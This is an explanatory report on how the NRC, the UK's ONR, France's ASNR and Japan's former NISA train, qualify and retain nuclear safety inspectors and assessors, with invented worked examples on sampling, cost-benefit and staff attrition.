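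Giving candidates long notice of the prepared case makes that part of the final assessment more like real work, in which inspectors can look things up and consult colleagues. Candidates could also get help with the answer, so the altered details are an important check that they understand it. The resident standards do not include an exercise in which assessors plant known equipment faults and count how many the candidate finds. A mentor can judge how a trainee deals with the problems that arise, but if the mentor and the trainee both overlook a fault, the trainee can still meet the standard.

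### Working outside one's own speciality

The NRC sometimes needs specialists on an inspection, such as welding experts, who have never qualified as inspectors. They may support the inspection, but they must work under the guidance of a fully qualified inspector.

If Ruth moves to fire protection after qualifying, she will have two years to meet the new speciality's requirements. She will get credit for training that the two specialities share and will not need to appear before another board, although an operator examiner who becomes an inspector must do so. Inspectors can hold several classifications if they keep all of them current. A supervisor can also give Ruth an inspection outside her classification after checking her knowledge and skills against the relevant standard.

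If Ruth stays in operations but moves to a plant with a different type of reactor, she must take the courses for that type as soon as feasible, and within two years. A fully qualified inspector could therefore spend most of two years at a plant before finishing the training on its design.

### Staying qualified

Ruth's training continues after the board. The NRC's *Maintaining Qualifications* (2025), Appendix D1 to the chapter, requires her to take further courses on risk assessment and on evaluating root cause reports by the end of the third calendar year after she qualifies. She also needs at least 72 hours of technical training every three years, or about three working days a year, including 36 hours that cover a simulator course. An engineering inspector needs only 36 hours over the same period. All inspectors also have annual refresher training on the Reactor Oversight Process, which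 may be a seminar or a document to read and sign.

The cycle can last longer than three years because the deadline is always the end of a calendar year. If Ruth takes a refresher in January 2024, her next is not due until December 2027. The NRC acknowledges this, but expects supervisors, who must also observe inspectors in the field, to notice if someone needs training sooner.

If an inspector misses a deadline, the supervisor must evaluate whether the inspector is still proficient. If so, the inspector can keep working alone while the supervisor applies for an extension. If not, the inspector must stop inspecting independently until the NRC has approved the extension and the supervisor is satisfied that remedial training has worked. A regional division director can extend a deadline by up to a year, and longer extensions need approval from headquarters.

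An inspector who lets a qualification lapse after moving to another post can still join a team inspection under the team leader's supervision. To inspect independently again, the inspector must complete the refresher training for the speciality and anything else the supervisor or division director considers necessary.

For operations inspectors, these rules count hours of training and set no minimum number of inspections. Examiners of control room operators, by contrast, must give at least one complete operating test every calendar year or be assessed by a chief examiner. Either is better evidence than course attendance that a person still has the skill.

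### What prompted the changes

The NRC publishes a revision history with each part of the chapter. Many entries record fixes to broken links or changes to office names, but some record requirements added after serious problems at plants.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. A task force studied the lessons for the NRC, and in 2004 the agency introduced the annual refresher training on the oversight process because the task force had recommended it. In 2005, the agency added the two-year deadline for training on a new type of reactor after its inspector general, who audits the NRC from within, recommended it.

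Reviews of two troubled plants, Fort Calhoun in Nebraska and San Onofre in California, later led the NRC to develop training on a plant's design basis (the conditions and requirements its equipment must meet) and on the rule for which changes a licensee may make without asking the agency first. According to the NRC, staff were adding the topics recommended after Fort Calhoun to the technology refresher courses in 2015. But the agency did not require engineering inspectors, whose work often concerns plant design, to take those courses until 2020.

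Staff feedback also led the NRC to add the emergency training for partly qualified inspectors and guidance on social media. In 2022, the NRC allowed alternative training programmes that develop the same competences as the existing one. It added the resident route to the chapter three years later.

To monitor the programme, the agency reviews board results, feedback forms and comments from regional representatives at least once a year. These can reveal a missing course or a topic that many candidates find difficult.

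## How do regulators prepare people to judge a safety case?

An NRC trainee can learn much of an inspector's job by visiting plants with experienced colleagues. An assessor has to find the weak point in a written argument that the licensee's engineers have already checked. This takes years of technical experience, so ONR recruits people who already have it and teaches them the law and its own methods.

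### Whom ONR recruits

In an advertisement for human factors inspectors that closed in July 2026, ONR asked for a degree in psychology, human factors or a related subject. Applicants also had to be eligible for, or well on the way to, chartered status, which a professional body grants to practitioners it considers competent. They needed experience of applying human factors in high-hazard, highly regulated industries and of working with safety cases. For security inspectors, who assess licensees' plans to prevent theft and sabotage, ONR wanted extensive security experience, the ability to analyse large volumes of technical data, and a readiness to make difficult decisions alone.

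Many such recruits will have helped to write safety cases. They know where the evidence comes from and which calculations tend to be rushed. But they are used to making a case convincing, whereas an assessor has to look for reasons it might be wrong. A degree and a chartership do not show whether someone can make that change.

### From limited to full warrant

New inspectors at the grade in the human factors advertisement receive training and mentoring throughout their first year, then a full warrant. Much of the compulsory training is legal. In its prospectus for the year to March 2024, ONR (2023) listed seven legal and regulatory courses that every inspector must take to get a full warrant. They cover effective regulation, the principles of law, how to read legislation, nuclear law, investigation, enforcement notices and personal safety on site. Candidates for the full warrant also take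 a test and an oral examination.

ONR classes its main courses on assessment as "foundation" training, which supports the move from a limited to a full warrant. *Mechanics of Nuclear Safety Assessment*, for all inspectors, covers the legal basis of assessment, the criteria for regulatory decisions and how to carry out an assessment. A second course, for nuclear safety inspectors, covers the core technical principles. ONR also recommends a workshop on reaching balanced judgements and writing them up. People who have taken all three can spend a day with colleagues debating the strengths and weaknesses of several assessments.

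An inspector must attend a legal update every five years to keep a full warrant. The update refreshes the inspector's ability to explain ONR's powers and the law behind them, and has no technical content. A full warrant is therefore good evidence that someone knows the law, but weaker evidence that they would notice a bad assumption in a safety case. ONR relies largely on careful recruitment, mentoring and having a colleague review each report to ensure that kind of technical judgement.

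### Scope and expectations

Suppose a licensee submits its safety case for new reactor cooling pumps, and ONR gives it to Helen, a fault studies specialist who has just received her full warrant. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022), by a principal inspector at ONR, describes how ONR expects her to work.

Helen first finds out why ONR needs the assessment. Usually another inspector has to decide whether to permit the work, and her conclusions must help with that decision. She and the other specialists then agree who will cover what. If she assumes that the electrical assessor will check how quickly the pumps restart after a power cut, and the electrical assessor assumes that she will, nobody checks it. She also has to judge whether she is qualified to assess everything in her scope. ONR runs short courses on other specialisms partly to help inspectors know the limits of their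 own knowledge. The half-day course on control and instrumentation is meant to let any inspector recognise a possible problem and take it to a specialist.

Next she checks that the submission is fit to assess. It should contain claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For example, the licensee might claim that two pumps can cool the reactor if the third fails, and offer the manufacturer's test results as evidence. The argument would explain why those tests represent the conditions in a real accident. Dallas warns assessors about submissions with masses of evidence and hardly any argument, or long arguments with little evidence. Helen can reject a poor submission if she tells the licensee exactly what is wrong with it. But licensees write safety cases for their own staff, so she should first consider whether the document works for those readers.

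Before reading much of the submission, Helen works out what a good one should cover. She starts from ONR's Safety Assessment Principles and the technical guides that explain them in more detail. For the pumps, she might list a power cut, a blocked inlet, a leak, a failure during maintenance, and a single fault that stops every pump. Then she compares her list with the document, so she will notice if the licensee has forgotten the blocked inlet. Someone who starts at page one is more likely to follow the licensee's reasoning and miss the omission. Dallas thinks omissions are often the most serious shortcomings, and gives this as the main reason for thinking independently first.

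A course can teach Helen to make such a list, but what she puts on it depends on how many causes of pump failure she already knows. This is probably the best argument for hiring specialists with long experience.

### Sampling and questions

Helen can seldom read everything, and ONR does not expect her to. She reviews the main claims broadly, then spends most of her time on matters that are important, new or uncertain, with a few samples from elsewhere. Dallas recommends "deep thin slice" sampling, in which the assessor picks a narrow subject and traces it down to the underlying evidence. Helen might take the claim that the pumps reach full flow within 30 seconds, find the calculation behind it, and then the test report behind the calculation. She could discover there that the manufacturer tested the pumps with cold water, although the water in an accident would be hot.

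She should also have some claims checked at the plant. For this kind of inspection, Dallas suggests that three or four samples are generally enough and that the inspector, not the licensee, should choose them. If time is short, the inspector should take fewer samples but examine each one just as thoroughly.

Small samples can easily miss errors. If one maintenance record in five contains an error, the chance that four records picked at random are all correct is about 41 percent (0.8⁴). A good inspector should do better by looking where she expects trouble, but only if she is right about where it is. Dallas calls the deep slice very good at revealing weaknesses that run through a whole submission, but gives no figures. The reasoning is sensible, since a team that used the wrong test once may well have done it elsewhere. When Helen finds a weakness, she therefore takes further samples and checks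 them for that weakness alone.

Helen needs different skills to question the licensee. An engineer may assure her in a meeting that the hot water makes no difference. If her judgement depends on this, she must ask for the evidence, even if the licensee has to repeat the original work to produce it. She can accept a spoken assurance on a less important matter, for instance if it is a plain fact that the speaker is competent to state. She then has it recorded with the speaker's name, so that the speaker stays aware of being formally responsible for it.

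Helen also has to resist pressure from licensees, who will want a quick answer when they have contractors waiting. Dallas allows ONR to give such a case priority, but not to make the assessment shallower to meet the licensee's schedule.

### Is the risk as low as reasonably practicable?

Even if every calculation is correct, Helen has to judge whether the licensee has done enough. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* sums up the test in two questions: what more could the licensee do to lower the risk, and why should it not do so? The only acceptable reason is that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

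Helen can usually start with "relevant good practice", meaning measures that ONR has already judged sufficient in similar circumstances. These need not be the best measures in use anywhere. Approved codes of practice carry the most weight, followed by regulators' published guidance, other written standards, and finally unwritten industry practice. A licensee may use other measures if they achieve the same result. In novel or unusual circumstances, established practice is usually only a starting point, and the licensee has to justify its measures in more detail.

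Some licensees support their argument with a cost-benefit analysis. The law does not specify how far the cost must exceed the benefit to be grossly disproportionate. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, John Locke, a former head of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggested a factor of about two for low risks to the public, around ten for higher risks to the public, and up to three for risks to workers.

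In an invented example, the licensee says that an extra pump would cost £5 million. It estimates that the pump would lower the chance of a £10 billion accident by 1 in 25,000 over the life of the plant, a benefit worth £400,000. The cost is 12.5 times the benefit, which looks grossly disproportionate even for a high risk. But Helen sees that £3 million of the cost is income lost during a shutdown that the plant needs for refuelling anyway, and ONR allows licensees to count only the additional cost of an outage. The allowable cost is £2 million, or five times the benefit, so at a high level of risk the licensee has not shown that it can leave the pump out. If the chance of an accident is also twice the licensee's estimate, the ratio falls to 2.5.

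Helen needs some economics to spot the first mistake and a good knowledge of faults to spot the second. She also has to remember that ONR does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument, or as a reason to reject relevant good practice without an equally good alternative. Whether the company can afford the pump is also irrelevant.

ONR has nine numerical targets for risk. Each has an upper level, above which ONR considers the risk unacceptable, and a lower level, below which it considers the risk broadly acceptable. The targets mainly help inspectors decide how much attention a risk deserves. An assessor who treats them as a pass mark has misunderstood the law. A licensee must still do everything reasonably practicable to reduce a risk that is below the lower level, and it can do everything reasonably practicable and still be left with an unacceptable risk.

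### The report

Helen's report has to state how far the submission meets specific items of good practice. A general remark that it meets "the intent" of the principles is not enough. She may have to defend her judgement years later, at a judicial review or an inquiry after an accident, by showing that a reasonable person with suitable qualifications would have carried out the same assessment.

She also rates the submission green, amber or red. ONR considers withholding permission if the rating is amber and withholds it if the rating is red. Helen rates the version the licensee formally submitted, so improvements she obtained afterwards do not count. Otherwise a licensee could submit weak cases, let ONR's assessors correct them and still look competent. If Helen had to insist on major changes, ONR follows up the failure in the licensee's own checking.

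### How the NRC qualifies technical reviewers

The NRC qualifies technical reviewers separately from inspectors. Inspectors and the examiners of control room operators follow Chapter 1245 of the Inspection Manual. Reactor technical reviewers, licence reviewers and project managers follow ADM-504, an internal instruction of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation that the agency last revised in April 2023.

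The agency's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) examined both programmes in its *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Qualification Programs* (2025). In both, new staff study on their own, attend courses and train on the job, then usually face an oral board. An older programme for people reviewing a planned nuclear waste repository gives an idea of the content. NRC's *Training Requirements and Qualification Journal for High-Level Waste Repository License Technical Reviewer* (2011) includes the study of federal regulations, regulatory guidance and industry codes, and requires trainees to go along on inspections and audits.

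The programmes for reviewers and inspectors differ mainly in how they credit experience and how often they expect continuing training. A reviewer with enough experience can qualify "without any further activity". The branch chief reviews what the person knows and writes a memo recommending qualification, which the division director must approve. Inspectors' managers can also give credit for earlier work, but against particular parts of a journal. Reviewers are expected to complete continuing training every six years, and inspectors every three.

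The shortcut makes some sense, because a specialist who has analysed reactor faults for 20 years would gain little from an introductory course and the agency needs the person's time. But it makes the NRC depend on the opinion of a branch chief, who may know less about the subject than the candidate. The longer interval is harder to justify, since methods of analysis change at least as fast as methods of inspection.

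The NRC has also had difficulty establishing who is qualified. NRC OIG checked whether 148 people in jobs that require a qualification had a record of one. They came from three divisions of the reactor office and from the regions' security risk analysts. The auditors and the division directors found records for 100, and another 41 were still in training. Nobody could produce a record for the other seven. All seven had years of technical experience, and the auditors gave no opinion on whether they were qualified. When an NRC commissioner asked in November 2024 how many qualified licensing and environmental reviewers the agency had, the human resources office had to gather lists from contacts across the agency.

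The reviews may still have been sound, but managers who do not know who is qualified cannot easily tell whether they have enough people for the next application. The NRC agreed to build a central tracking system. In its January 2026 response to NRC OIG, it said it aimed to revise ADM-504 and its other main programmes by 30 September 2026.

### France merges its experts with its regulator

ONR and the NRC employ many of their own assessors, while other countries leave much of the analysis to a technical support organisation. In France, for example, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) used to take the decisions, and the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN) did research and gave expert advice. Under a law of May 2024, the two merged on 1 January 2025 to form a single authority, ASNR (2025).

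ASN had depended heavily on IRSN, which delivered 399 pieces of work to it in 2024, including 179 expert opinions, according to ASNR. IRSN was also much larger. According to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, 1,600 employees from IRSN and 500 officials from ASN were joining the new body.

According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the government argued that a single independent body would strengthen control over nuclear safety, bring skills together and make technical reviews and decisions more efficient. The argument has some merit. When experts and decision-makers work for the same body, an official can ask an analyst what a result means without commissioning another opinion, and the analyst learns earlier which questions matter.

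Opponents of the merger feared that the advice would become less independent. CGT, one of France's largest trade unions, argued in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* that whoever takes a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it. An analyst who knows that the head of the organisation wants to approve a reactor may soften a conclusion, or a manager may ask for another draft. With two organisations, the authority can overrule the experts' advice but does not write it. CGT represents employees whom the merger might affect, so it had interests of its own, but this does not make its argument wrong.

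Parliament responded to this concern by asking for internal rules on the relation between expert assessment and decision-making. ASN reported that the new authority adopted them in January 2025. Such rules can keep the two jobs separate within one organisation. ONR does something similar when Helen writes the assessment and another inspector makes the decision. This arrangement protects her less than a separate employer would, because she and the decision-maker still answer to the same chief inspector.

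The merger also created immediate difficulties. The authority at first placed the two organisations side by side, with some shared functions, and had to reconcile their different methods of management and budgeting. ASN called the work of giving everyone the same computer systems "colossal and costly", though it expected eventual savings. It will take several years to see whether reviews have become faster, and longer to see whether their quality has changed.

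### When the regulator cannot check the analysis

ONR lets contractors contribute to assessments but reserves the regulatory decisions for its own inspectors. The IAEA wants regulators to have a "knowledgeable customer" on staff. This person does not have to repeat a contractor's whole analysis, since a rough calculation is often enough to show that something is wrong.

Suppose a contractor reports that a pump can remove 12 megawatts of heat from a reactor by moving 100 kilograms of water a second, and that the water warms by 20 degrees Celsius as it passes through. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the heat removed is 100 × 4.2 × 20 = 8,400 kilowatts, or 8.4 megawatts. The contractor's figures cannot all be right. An engineer can do this calculation in a minute, but a regulator without one might accept the report because it is long and comes from a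 respected firm.

Such a regulator also has trouble asking the right question. If it asks the contractor to check the flow calculation, it may get a correct answer and never learn that the inlet can block. When the licensee's experts disagree with the contractor's, it has no good way to decide between them, and hiring a third expert only gives it another opinion to judge. It may end up siding with the more confident speaker, or with the licensee, which usually knows the plant best and has the most to gain from approval.

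## Why do regulators struggle to hire and keep these people?

Engineers who can catch a mistake in a contractor's analysis are as useful to the companies that design, build and run reactors as they are to regulators. If a regulator advertises for a fault studies specialist with 15 years' experience, most of the candidates will already work for a licensee, a reactor designer or a consultancy. These employers can often pay more. A specialist who gets a plant running again a day early may save the company more than a year's salary, while a regulator has to pay its staff from taxes or from fees that the industry wants to keep low.

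The competition gets worse when a country decides to build new reactors. Developers need engineers to write safety cases and the regulator needs more assessors to review them, so both try to hire the same people. Universities can train more engineers, but today's students will need many years to gain the experience that ONR asks for.

New recruits also need time before they can work alone. The NRC gives inspectors up to 24 months to qualify, and until then they take up experienced colleagues' time. Fully replacing a qualified inspector who resigns can therefore take more than two years, even if the regulator finds a good candidate quickly.

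### How many recruits does a team of 100 need?

Suppose a regulator needs 100 fully qualified inspectors and training takes two years. Recruits start each January, and trainees leave at the same rate as everyone else. All the figures in this example are invented.

If 6 percent of a regulator's 100 staff leave each year, six trainees must qualify each year to replace them. Some trainees will also leave before they finish. If they leave at the same rate during two years of training, the regulator has to hire 6 ÷ 0.94² people a year, or about 6.8. If the rate is 12 percent, it has to hire 12 ÷ 0.88², or about 15.5.

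| | 6 percent leave each year | 12 percent leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified inspectors lost each year | 6 | 12 |
| Recruits needed each year | 6.8 | 15.5 |
| Trainees at the start of each year | 13 | 29 |
| Total staff on the payroll | 113 | 129 |

Doubling the rate of loss more than doubles the number of recruits, because more of the trainees leave too.

Many regulators can't add 29 posts for trainees. A regulator with only 100 posts in total will have about 88 qualified inspectors at the lower rate and 77 at the higher one. If teaching each trainee takes up one day a week of a qualified colleague's time, the regulator has the equivalent of 86 inspectors left for its own work at the lower rate and 73 at the higher one.

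Much of the damage from a hiring freeze comes later. If the regulator hires nobody for a year, people it recruited earlier will still finish their training, so the number of qualified inspectors may hold steady for a while. But two years after the freeze began, no trainees are ready to replace the inspectors who have left. At the higher rate of loss, the team has shrunk from 100 to 88 by then, and it falls to about 77 over the following year before the next group qualifies. By that time, managers may think the freeze is no longer a problem.

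### Britain makes its regulator independent

Britain was short of nuclear inspectors in the 2000s, when the government was preparing for new power stations. The inspectors then worked for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The reform that followed began with a 2008 white paper on nuclear power, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), an official review of the new arrangements. Tim Stone then reviewed nuclear regulation for the government and recommended an independent governing body for the regulator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) started in 2011 as an interim agency inside HSE. In 2014 it became a public corporation, a state-owned body that runs its own affairs at arm's length from ministers.

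The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy concluded that this status gives ONR enough financial and organisational flexibility to do its job and suits a body that has to build its capability. The review team interviewed more than 40 people from outside ONR and found that ONR was respected for its technical ability. This is some evidence that independence helped, or at least did no harm. But the freedom to manage its own finances does not give ONR the money to match a reactor company's offer. Ministers remain accountable for ONR's performance, and ONR agrees its budget assumptions with the government.

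The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) may be able to pay more for a few scarce specialists, but it would struggle to raise everyone's pay to compete with industry. In its corporate plan for 2025 to 2026, it set a budget of £110.7 million, 4.8 percent more than it had spent the year before (ONR, 2025). Most of the increase was for assessing new reactor designs, and ONR also promised efficiency savings of at least 2 percent.

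ONR made "capacity and capability" its first priority for the year. Three of the four top risks in its plan concern staff or what they know: turnover among senior leaders, a lack of workforce capability, and the loss of critical information through poor knowledge management. The fourth is funding. Listing these risks does not prove that ONR has too few inspectors, but a shortage would matter because ONR expected to work on reactor designs from Rolls-Royce, GE-Hitachi, Holtec and Westinghouse, oversee the construction of four large reactors, and assess safety cases for keeping four older power stations open longer. The companies behind these projects need many of the same engineers as ONR.

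The plan left some longer-term questions open. The government had just set up an independent Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to look for improvements in the whole system, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) postponed its strategy for the years to 2030 until the taskforce had reported. Meanwhile, ONR had to keep recruiting people who might not work alone until the new strategy was in force.

### Departures from the NRC

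The NRC's losses have been much larger. At the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026) in May, its chief human capital officer, Jennifer Golder, said that 510 permanent employees had left and only 59 had joined between 1 January 2025 and 19 April 2026. The departure figures exclude the office of the inspector general. About two thirds of those who left retired, and most of the others resigned. The 510 included 112 people who accepted a government offer to resign at a later date, most of whom left at the beginning of 2026.

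The agency probably lost more experience than the numbers show. Golder said many of those who left had long service and deep knowledge, and that a wave of senior leaders had retired or gone to work in industry. At a Senate hearing the same month, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said interns and fellows would replace the agency's most experienced people and called the situation "an unsustainable dynamic", according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

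The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024) had already noted that a third of the staff were eligible to retire. Such people can stay for years or leave at short notice with a pension, so a change in working conditions may persuade many of them to go at once. The retirements Golder reported come to about 340 people, roughly a third of those who would have been eligible at the time of the audit.

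The auditors nevertheless judged that the agency was good at keeping staff. They relied on staff surveys and on an attrition rate (the share of staff who leave in a year) of 7.4 percent in fiscal year 2023, which was normal for the federal government. Their conclusion was reasonable at the time, but one good year is a poor guide to the next. Attrition was also higher in some specialities. More than 10 percent of health physicists, who work to protect people from radiation, left that year.

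Golder said the agency's attrition had averaged about 7 percent over the past 20 years. It reached 12.4 percent in fiscal 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). The article defends the agency's reforms and summarises a new report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The two attrition rates are close to the 6 and 12 percent in the invented example. The NRC's headcount fell from 2,957 to 2,477 over the two years to June 2026.

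The NRC also has fewer people than its budget allows. Its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) lists a budget for 2,802 full-time posts in fiscal 2026, of which the agency expects to use 2,453, about 12 percent fewer. The White House has proposed cutting 196 posts in fiscal 2027, but even that budget would pay for about 150 more people than the NRC expects to employ this year. Money for posts is therefore not the immediate obstacle.

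The gap between hiring and departures has narrowed since the government lifted its hiring freeze for the NRC in January 2026:

| Period | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 17 | 289 |
| April to June 2026 | 55 | 68 |

The NRC's own figures for April to June do not support Freedom Bunker's claim that hires outnumbered departures by the spring. At that quarter's rate of departures, the agency would lose about 11 percent of its staff in a year. Golder expects the rate to return to 7 or 8 percent from 2027. She may be right, since the agency has finished its reorganisation and she knows of no plans for another resignation offer, but one quarter is too short to tell.

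The agency also has trouble forecasting how many staff it will lose. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General recommended that the agency's workforce plans account for people who leave for reasons other than retirement. In August 2026, the NRC replied that it was still considering how to estimate those departures. A plan that counted only retirements would have missed about a third of recent departures. GAO's September report on the agency's staffing, *Nuclear Power*, also calls for a better assessment of its workforce needs.

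### How long does it take to hire someone?

In fiscal 2023 the NRC took an average of 148 days to fill a post, from identifying the need to the recruit's first day. The rest of the federal government averaged 101 days, and the official goal was 80. The NRC Office of the Inspector General ranked the agency 23rd of 24 medium-sized agencies. The NRC wanted to hire 400 people that year and hired 281.

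The auditors blamed a cumbersome process and overworked human resources specialists, many of whom had left. One specialist said it could take two years to get used to "the NRC way" of doing things. Another said updating the records for a single hire took 35 minutes, because the information had to go into three systems. Managers had no access to the tracking system, so they had to ask the specialists for updates on vacancies.

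The agency has since simplified its hiring. At the May 2026 briefing, officials reported that it took an average of 53 days for a candidate to accept an offer, not including background checks. Measured to the first day at work, the average was 100 days, compared with 130 before the freeze.

This is a real improvement if the figures are right, but they are hard to compare. The NRC's *Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Briefing* (2025) gave the 2023 average as 159 days, not 148, and the auditors found no hiring time on record for nearly 35 percent of that year's external recruits. The recent average probably covers few people, since the agency had hired only 59 people in 16 months. Hiring may slow again as the NRC tries to fill hundreds of posts.

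Faster hiring helps, but much less than keeping people. In the invented example with 12 percent losses, hiring each year's 16 or so recruits 48 days earlier would gain the regulator about two person-years of work a year. Cutting losses to 6 percent would mean 16 fewer trainees on the payroll at any time.

### Would higher pay solve the problem?

Pay matters, but little evidence shows how much a regulator gains by raising it. Competitive salaries helped Britain's Care Quality Commission fill its radiation posts, while the Health and Safety Executive failed to add inspectors. But the two recruit for different work, and salary may not be the only reason their results differed.

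The NRC already offers extra payments to people who join, relocate or stay. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023), a report on the NRC's readiness to license new kinds of reactor, found that the NRC did not know whether these payments worked because it had no benchmarks to judge them against, and recommended that it create some. The NRC generally agreed with GAO's recommendations, and in 2025 it said it was developing measures and expected to finish by September 2026. The recommendation was still open in June 2026, when GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) urged the NRC's chairman to give it high priority. The NRC had not implemented any of GAO's priority recommendations since May 2025.

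The agency could run a simple but useful evaluation by offering a payment for some hard-to-fill posts and not for similar ones, then comparing how many candidates accept and how many are still there three years later. It would also need better records of why candidates decline. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined 161 declined offers from fiscal 2023 and found no useful explanation in the notes for half of them.

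According to Golder, exit surveys show that the main reasons for leaving are limits on working from home, stress and pay. Higher salaries would directly address only the last of these. Flexible working might be a cheaper way to keep some specialists, but it would not help with resident inspectors, who have to be at the plant. Departures may also lead to more departures, because covering for those who leave adds to the stress of those who stay.

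The law limits what the NRC can pay its most senior experts. NRC executive director Mike King told commissioners that the agency's retention payments were running into statutory limits on total pay. Bonuses can therefore do little to keep the people who would be hardest to replace. Exempting certain technical posts from the limits would cost less than a general pay rise, but Congress would have to change the law.

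### Graduates, borrowed staff and contractors

Graduate schemes let a regulator train people before industry can hire them away. The NRC's apprenticeship lasts 18 months, with three months of basic training and then three five-month placements, at least one at a regional office or plant. The first three groups, in 2020, 2022 and 2024, produced a total of 71 graduates. The agency planned to take 30 apprentices in July 2026 and will now recruit a new group every year.

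Even if all 30 stay, they will replace only a small part of what the agency has lost. They will also need several more years of learning from experienced staff to develop the judgement of the people who retired. When Commissioner Douglas Weaver asked how many earlier apprentices were still at the agency, officials said they had the data but would have to get back to him. The figure matters because if most apprentices leave for industry after five years, the NRC is paying to train other employers' staff.

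Internships cost less and let the regulator and the intern find out whether they suit each other. Over two years, 75 summer interns moved to longer student placements, and 25 people on such placements became permanent employees.

A regulator can also borrow people through secondments, in which an employee works for another organisation for a fixed period and then returns. Someone from a reactor company would bring up-to-date knowledge, but might hesitate to criticise a future colleague's work. Borrowing from another regulator avoids this problem but leaves a gap there. Neither arrangement adds to the number of specialists in the country, and both work best for short peaks in work. The NRC has done something similar internally. When it prepared for the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan, other regions and headquarters supplied about half of the inspection support, according to NRC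 slides. The agency also shares examiners of control room operators between regions, and says this has let it hold examinations on time.

Contractors are useful for similar peaks in workload, and for rare subjects that wouldn't keep an employee busy all year. But the regulator still needs someone who can tell whether the contractor's work is right, and contracting firms hire from the same pool of specialists. If an assessor resigns and comes back as a contractor, the regulator gets the expertise back, probably at a higher price, but loses a mentor for its trainees.

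Shortening the training itself would help with every recruit. The NRC reported that resident inspectors in the pilot of its newer qualification route reached basic qualification one to two months sooner. The agency also lets staff skip some courses by passing a test, which can save up to 70 hours per course. These savings are small compared with a two-year programme. Going much further would be risky unless the agency checked that people who trained faster did the job equally well.

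### Doing more with fewer people

The NRC's leaders accept that they need to recruit, but argue that the agency can do its work with fewer people than before. Freedom Bunker quotes chairman Ho Nieh telling lawmakers that the NRC hired many people for an expected wave of applications in the 2000s, and that this time it is changing how it makes decisions instead. Most of those earlier projects were never completed. Weaver similarly told the Senate, "We're fundamentally changing the way we do licensing."

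In the leaders' favour, the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Officials told GAO that efficiency measures could mean the agency needs about 300 fewer full-time posts. That would close most of the gap between its budgeted and actual staff. According to the article, most of the people GAO consulted were not worried about the agency's ability to ensure safety or review applications on time.

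However, the estimate of 300 posts is the agency's own, and GAO considered it too soon to assess the effect of the changes. To check the estimate, someone would have to forecast how many applications will arrive and how many hours each will take under the new rules, then work out how many qualified reviewers are needed. Freedom Bunker acknowledges that GAO did not do this calculation. Finishing a review early also doesn't prove that the reviewers found everything they should have.

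The agency is also cutting inspection hours. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that, according to officials, the cuts would not affect the inspectors stationed at plants. If the hours the NRC is cutting produced little, this is a sensible way to use scarce staff. But an employee told Nilsen that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. Fewer inspections also give trainees fewer chances to watch experienced inspectors at work, just as the agency is trying to replace the experts it has lost.

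## What expertise did Japan's regulator lack before Fukushima, and what changed?

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated Japan's reactors until 2012, never had enough experts. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down.

Two official inquiries examined NISA's part in the accident. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up NAIIC (2012), the first independent commission in its history. NAIIC's ten members held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*, and concluded that the disaster was "clearly man-made" (Common Dreams, *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel*, 2012). The government appointed its own committee, ICANPS, chaired by Yotaro Hatamura, an engineer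 known for his work on how accidents happen (*Lessons From Fukushima*). The IAEA published a third account, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, in 2015.

### A regulator inside the energy ministry

NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. Like most Japanese civil servants, its officials changed posts every two or three years. An official might review reactors for two years and then move to trade policy, or to the office that promoted nuclear energy. By comparison, the NRC allows new inspectors up to two years just to qualify.

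NISA's director-general in March 2011, Nobuaki Terasaka, had studied economics. Prime Minister Naoto Kan later complained that he could not get clear technical answers from Terasaka. A regulator can manage with an economist in charge if experienced engineers work directly below, but NISA had few such engineers.

NISA's inspectors were not ready for an emergency either. ICANPS criticised the inspectors stationed at Fukushima Daiichi, who left the plant on 12 March, returned the next day on the minister's orders and left again on 14 March. During that time, NISA depended on TEPCO for nearly all its information about the reactors.

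For technical analysis, NISA relied on the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a support body of about 400 people that the government created in 2003. JNES checked licensees' calculations against its own and carried out some of the legally required inspections. Many of its experts had come from reactor manufacturers and power companies. Its independence was also doubtful in practice. Japanese newspapers reported in 2011 that JNES had copied inspection documents from drafts written by the companies it was inspecting. NISA's officials were poorly placed to notice because few stayed long enough to become the "knowledgeable customer" that the IAEA recommends.

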